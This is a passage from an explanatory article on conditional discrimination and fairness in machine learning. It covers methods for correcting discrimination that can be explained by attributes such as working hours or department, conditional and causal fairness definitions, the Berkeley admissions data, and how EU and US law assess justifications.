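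Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders left out gender, income, relationship status, marital status and occupation to keep gender from influencing the clusters. They describe the omitted attributes as exceptionally highly correlated with gender, although earlier in the paper they list occupation among those only weakly related to it. Omitting occupation matters because many people would consider it a better reason for a difference in income than most of the remaining attributes.

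The clusters also conflict with the paper's first condition, that the law or an expert must approve each explanation. The clustering used all the remaining attributes, including race and native country, which nobody had approved as reasons for a difference in income. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders present the experiment only as an illustration and leave the best way of grouping people to later work.

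In 2013 Calders and other co-authors instead grouped people with similar propensity scores. A propensity score here is the estimated probability that a person is a man, given the explanatory attributes. If the estimates are good, the men and women in a group will have similar hours and experience on average, even if no two match exactly. An expert can choose which attributes go into the score, and adding one doesn't multiply the number of groups.

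Fixed groups still have arbitrary borders, and two people on opposite sides of a border may be more alike than two people in the same group. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) draws on situation testing, which compares a person with the most similar people of each gender. It reports advantages over requiring equal acceptance rates within groups.

### The need for sensitive data

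Like the global methods, both local methods need the gender of everyone in the training data to compute the acceptance rates and choose whose labels to change. Checking the finished classifier's decisions for discrimination also requires the applicants' gender. The methods allow only two groups, so an analyst correcting for ethnicity would have to reduce it to two categories.

Organisations often don't have this information, and privacy law can discourage them from collecting it. In Custers and colleagues' book, the legal scholar Bart Schermer argues that a ban on processing sensitive data may have to give way if it prevents people from detecting discrimination. Žliobaitė and Custers similarly conclude in a 2016 article that developers may need sensitive personal data to keep their decision models from discriminating.

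EU data protection law restricts data about ethnicity, religion and health more tightly than data about gender, so the problem is greater for ethnic discrimination than for the paper's examples. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and university admissions. They may process these specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

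## Testing whether the explanation is legitimate: later conditional and causal definitions

### Equal rates among comparable people

The local methods compare men and women who share an explanatory attribute and remove whatever difference is left. Later researchers turned the same comparison into a definition of fairness. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define conditional statistical parity for decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. If the number of prior convictions is a legitimate factor, a rule meets the definition when it detains the same proportion of black and white defendants with the same number of convictions. In symbols,

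E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

Here X is everything known about a defendant, d(X) is the probability of detention, g(X) is the racial group and ℓ(X) stands for the legitimate factors. Among people with the same legitimate factors, the average detention rate doesn't depend on the group.

The 2011 constraint is stricter than conditional statistical parity because it also fixes what the equal rates should be. The university that cut its acceptance rate for medicine to 10 percent for both men and women would satisfy conditional statistical parity but not the 2011 constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe local massaging as leaving the overall rate within each group unchanged. That would keep the number of students accepted to medicine in Example 2 at 170, whereas the 2011 method raises it to 200.

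Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how such constraints affect violent crime, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They compared rules that each detained 30 percent of defendants. Compared with detaining the riskiest 30 percent, requiring equal overall detention rates for black and white defendants raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 9 percent. Requiring equal rates among defendants with similar numbers of convictions raised it by 4 percent. The 4 percent figure depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate, and if every attribute does, the definition imposes no constraint. Both estimates also rely on later arrests for violent crime being a sound measure of risk, whereas "Handling Conditional Discrimination" starts from labels that are presumed to be biased.

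Ritov, Sun and Zhao give a more general definition in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017). A quantity x satisfies conditional parity if, among people with the same value of z, its distribution is the same in every group. The quantity can be a price or a score as well as a yes-or-no decision. If z is empty, this is the older requirement of equal rates overall. If z is the true outcome, it is equalised odds, which compares error rates.

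They tested it on 98,441 car insurance quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with no accidents, with only the postal code varying. Even among areas with the same average losses, quotes from seven of nine insurers in California varied with the minority share of the population. Those averages covered all drivers in an area, not just drivers like the teacher, so real differences in risk could explain some of this variation. Ritov and colleagues warn that conditional parity becomes an empty requirement if z includes a proxy for race, such as the postal code itself.

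Only some of the later definitions clearly draw on this work. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite the 2013 journal version for their definition, together with a 2012 paper by Dwork and others. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) cites both the 2011 and 2013 papers for the same idea, which it calls conditional demographic parity. Ritov and colleagues cite neither paper, and they could easily have reached the idea from older statistical work on university admissions.

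By 2024 there were still few methods for explanatory attributes with many values, such as working hours. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* mentions only one earlier method designed for them, from *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020). That method adds a penalty for unfairness during training instead of changing the records.

### A causal objection

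All these definitions take the explanatory attribute as given. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, consider the 2011 method a step in the right direction but object that it gives no way to distinguish a meaningful split of the data from a misleading one. They give two invented examples of a university with programmes in computer science (CS) and electrical engineering (EE). Each cell shows the number of applicants and the percentage accepted.

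| First example | CS, women | CS, men | EE, women | EE, men | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low test score | 450 (20%) | 150 (20%) | 150 (40%) | 450 (40%) | 600 (25%) | 600 (35%) |
| High test score | 300 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 100 (70%) | 300 (70%) | 400 (55%) | 400 (65%) |

The university accepts 37 percent of women and 47 percent of men (the paper misprints the second figure as 46). The ten-point gap remains among both low and high scorers when applicants are split by test score. Since men and women have the same scores, D_expl is zero and all ten points count as unexplained. Yet men and women with the same score in the same programme have the same chance of admission. The gap comes entirely from the choice of programme, and a correction based on test scores would discriminate against men.

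Žliobaitė and colleagues would not have chosen the test score here, because their second condition requires the explanation to be related to gender. But it doesn't require the explanation to be complete, so an analyst could choose an attribute weakly related to gender, overlook the programme, and make much the same mistake.

| Second example | CS, women | CS, men | EE, women | EE, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
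| Low test score | 450 (30%) | 150 (36%) | 600 (40%) | 200 (45%) |
| High test score | 300 (50%) | 100 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| All | 750 (38%) | 250 (38%) | 900 (47%) | 300 (47%) |

In the second example, splitting by programme shows no gap. Splitting by both programme and score shows that women with low scores are five or six points behind men, and women with high scores are ten points ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the university might be rejecting some strong men to hide its treatment of weaker women. Even if D_bad were computed using both attributes, these opposite gaps would nearly cancel. Local massaging would correct all four gaps, but only if the analyst thought to combine the two attributes.

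To find the right split, Zhang and colleagues draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Gender can affect admission directly, if the committee takes it into account, or indirectly, through the applicant's choice of programme. A block set is a set of attributes that shuts off every route from gender to the decision except the direct one. It must not include consequences of the decision, such as whether the applicant later enrolled. If men and women who match on every attribute in a block set still have different acceptance rates, the difference is the direct effect of gender.

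Test score alone is not a block set at this university, because it leaves open the route through the programme. Programme alone is a block set, and so is programme together with test score. The second example shows that a valid block set can still be too coarse. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the block set containing all the direct causes of the decision other than gender. If every gap within that set is below the chosen threshold, so is every gap within any other block set.

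### A re-test of the local methods

Zhang and colleagues used this criterion to test local massaging and local preferential sampling on the Adult and Dutch census data. They counted the subgroups in which men's and women's acceptance rates differed by more than five percentage points, a threshold they took from British legislation of 1975.

| | Subgroups | Over 5 points before correction | After local massaging | After local preferential sampling |
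|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 376 | 139 | 97 | 108 |
| Dutch census | 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The Adult result is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute to two values and then split the data by all nine attributes other than gender and income, creating many small subgroups. In a subgroup of 50 men and 50 women who all have a 24 percent chance of a high income, more than half the time chance alone will produce a gap of over five points. Of the 139 gaps, 90 favoured men and 49 favoured women, and the mean gap was only 0.4 points.

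Zhang and colleagues report 65,123 people, although the Adult dataset has 48,842. The difference of 16,281 is exactly the size of the dataset's standard test file, so they probably included that file twice.

Chance can't explain the Dutch result. The census has about 60,000 records in only 12 subgroups, formed by education and age, and before correction the gaps ranged from 6 to 44 points, all in favour of men. But the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the local methods, because Zhang and colleagues corrected for one attribute after another and then judged the result on education and age together. Each correction can disturb an earlier one. If they had combined education and age, as Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest when there are several explanatory attributes, local massaging would have equalised the rates in all 12 subgroups by construction.

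The re-test is therefore better evidence about the choice of attributes than about the relabelling. Local massaging also changed far more records than the two methods Zhang and colleagues propose, about 30,000 in the Dutch data compared with fewer than 9,000. This is partly because their methods stop once a gap is down to five points, while local massaging is meant to bring it to zero.

### The Berkeley admissions data

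The best-known real example of the problem dates from autumn 1973, when the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. In a 1975 article, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell examined the decisions department by department and found a small bias in favour of women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either gender.

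Statistics textbooks often print the figures for six of the departments. Each cell again shows applicants and the percentage admitted.

| Department | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 108 (82%) | 825 (62%) |
| B | 25 (68%) | 560 (63%) |
| C | 593 (34%) | 325 (37%) |
| D | 375 (35%) | 417 (33%) |
| E | 393 (24%) | 191 (28%) |
| F | 341 (7%) | 373 (6%) |

With department as the explanatory attribute, the 2011 formulas give a total difference of 14.2 points. The explainable difference is 17.8 points, so D_bad is −3.6, a small advantage for women. Nearly all of it comes from department A. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, attribute the variation between departments to chance, but a 20-point gap among more than 900 applicants is too large for that. (They also print 313 instead of 353 for the men admitted to department B, which hardly changes the result.)

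This comparison shows only that departments did not, on the whole, admit women at lower rates than men. It can't rule out discrimination that depends on something missing from the table. The statistician William Kruskal made this objection to Bickel, using applicants' state of residence as an example. Suppose half of a department's male applicants and half of its female applicants come from outside the state. The department accepts every man from outside the state and every woman from inside it, and rejects everyone else. Half of each sex gets in, so the department looks fair, although any rejected applicant would have got in as a member of the other sex. The objection also applies to Zhang and colleagues' block sets, because they depend on the causal graph being correct.

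The figures also do not show why women applied to different departments. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) concludes that the outcome may still be unfair even if every admissions decision was fair, and that judging the outcome requires a view about why applicants chose as they did. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that a department advertised its programme in a way that discouraged women from applying. Using department as the explanatory attribute would then excuse part of the department's conduct.

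### Deciding which routes are acceptable

A block set isolates the direct effect of gender, but doesn't settle whether the indirect effects are acceptable. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) mark some attributes in the graph as resolving variables, which gender influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any route leads to it from gender without passing through a resolving variable. If department is a resolving variable, the route from gender through department to admission is acceptable, but a direct route from gender to admission would still be unresolved discrimination.

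Kilbertus and colleagues compare this with the "explanatory features" of the 2013 paper, which they describe as a related, non-causal idea. The difference matters because they also prove that no measure based only on the recorded data, such as D_bad, can detect unresolved discrimination in every case. In their proof, two processes produce identical data. In one, the best predictor uses only a resolving variable. In the other, it adds gender to a different attribute, and the sum happens to equal the resolving variable for every person. Only the second is discriminatory, and telling them apart requires knowing the process. Such exact coincidences are rare in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that they arise easily when someone designs a predictor.

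Marking whole attributes as resolving or not is still rather crude. Some women may choose a department out of interest, and others because another department discouraged them. If department is a resolving variable, both routes count as acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues recognise that a full analysis would judge each route separately, but consider this tedious in practice.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, takes its standard from US law, where a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group has a "disparate impact". An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity if it is relevant to the job. The paper divides a gap among the causal routes that produce it and counts as discriminatory only the part from routes that business necessity doesn't cover. If the only routes in Example 2 are the direct one and the one through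 the programme, the direct route accounts for 10 points and the programme route for 12. The discriminatory part is 10 points if business necessity covers the choice of programme and 22 if it doesn't.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use the same idea to connect two definitions that had seemed incompatible. If business necessity covers no route, the right standard is equal acceptance rates overall. If it covers every route, the standard is predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for each group. Most real cases lie between the two, as the 2011 paper argued using the example of working hours.

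An effect can be too large even when it follows an accepted route. A classifier that applies a threshold can turn a small difference in two people's predicted chances, say 51 and 49 percent, into the difference between acceptance and rejection. *Mind the Gap* (2024) separates weak from strong business necessity. Both allow predicted chances to differ along an accepted route as much as real outcomes do, but only strong necessity also allows the extra difference that the threshold creates. The local methods can have the same problem, since a decision tree trained on corrected data can still make unequal predictions in this way.

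### Who decides

This mathematics cannot determine whether working hours or choice of department is a legitimate explanation. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* lets decision-makers, or those who inspect the system, choose the "fair variables". This is flexible, but an organisation could choose variables that excuse its own discrimination. For example, the consultancy firm in the 2011 paper's introduction would presumably have chosen criminal records.

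Under EU law, once a claimant has made a convincing case that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group, the organisation must either show that the rule did not cause the disadvantage or justify it. Wachter and colleagues explain that a justification requires a legitimate aim and means that are necessary and proportionate. National courts judge this case by case, so there is no list of approved explanatory attributes.

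Even working hours, the 2011 paper's main example, need a justification. In the *Gerster* case, the Bavarian civil service counted only two thirds of some part-time employees' years of service when considering them for promotion. Women made up 87 percent of its part-time staff. The European Court of Justice held that this practice was discriminatory unless the employer could justify it objectively.

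Wachter and colleagues want software to supply evidence to courts and leave the verdict to the courts. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares women's share of accepted applicants with their share of rejected applicants, among applicants who have the same legitimate attributes. For medicine in Example 2, women make up 71 percent of those accepted and 82 percent of those rejected, so there is a disparity. Wachter and colleagues credit the 2013 paper with first proposing the test behind this measure, although they say statisticians had used the same approach for more than 45 years. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), which examines the same measure, also cites the 2013 paper.

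The measure has no fixed threshold for discrimination, because EU courts have never set a general one. In *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice considered a rule that 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women could satisfy. It found the 8.5-point difference too small to amount to indirect discrimination, though that difference is well above the threshold Zhang and colleagues used.

The US federal government has largely stopped checking whether an explanation for unequal outcomes is legitimate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Employees can still sue, because neither step could repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to employment law in 1991. But with fewer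 cases from federal agencies, employers will less often have to prove that their explanation is a business necessity.
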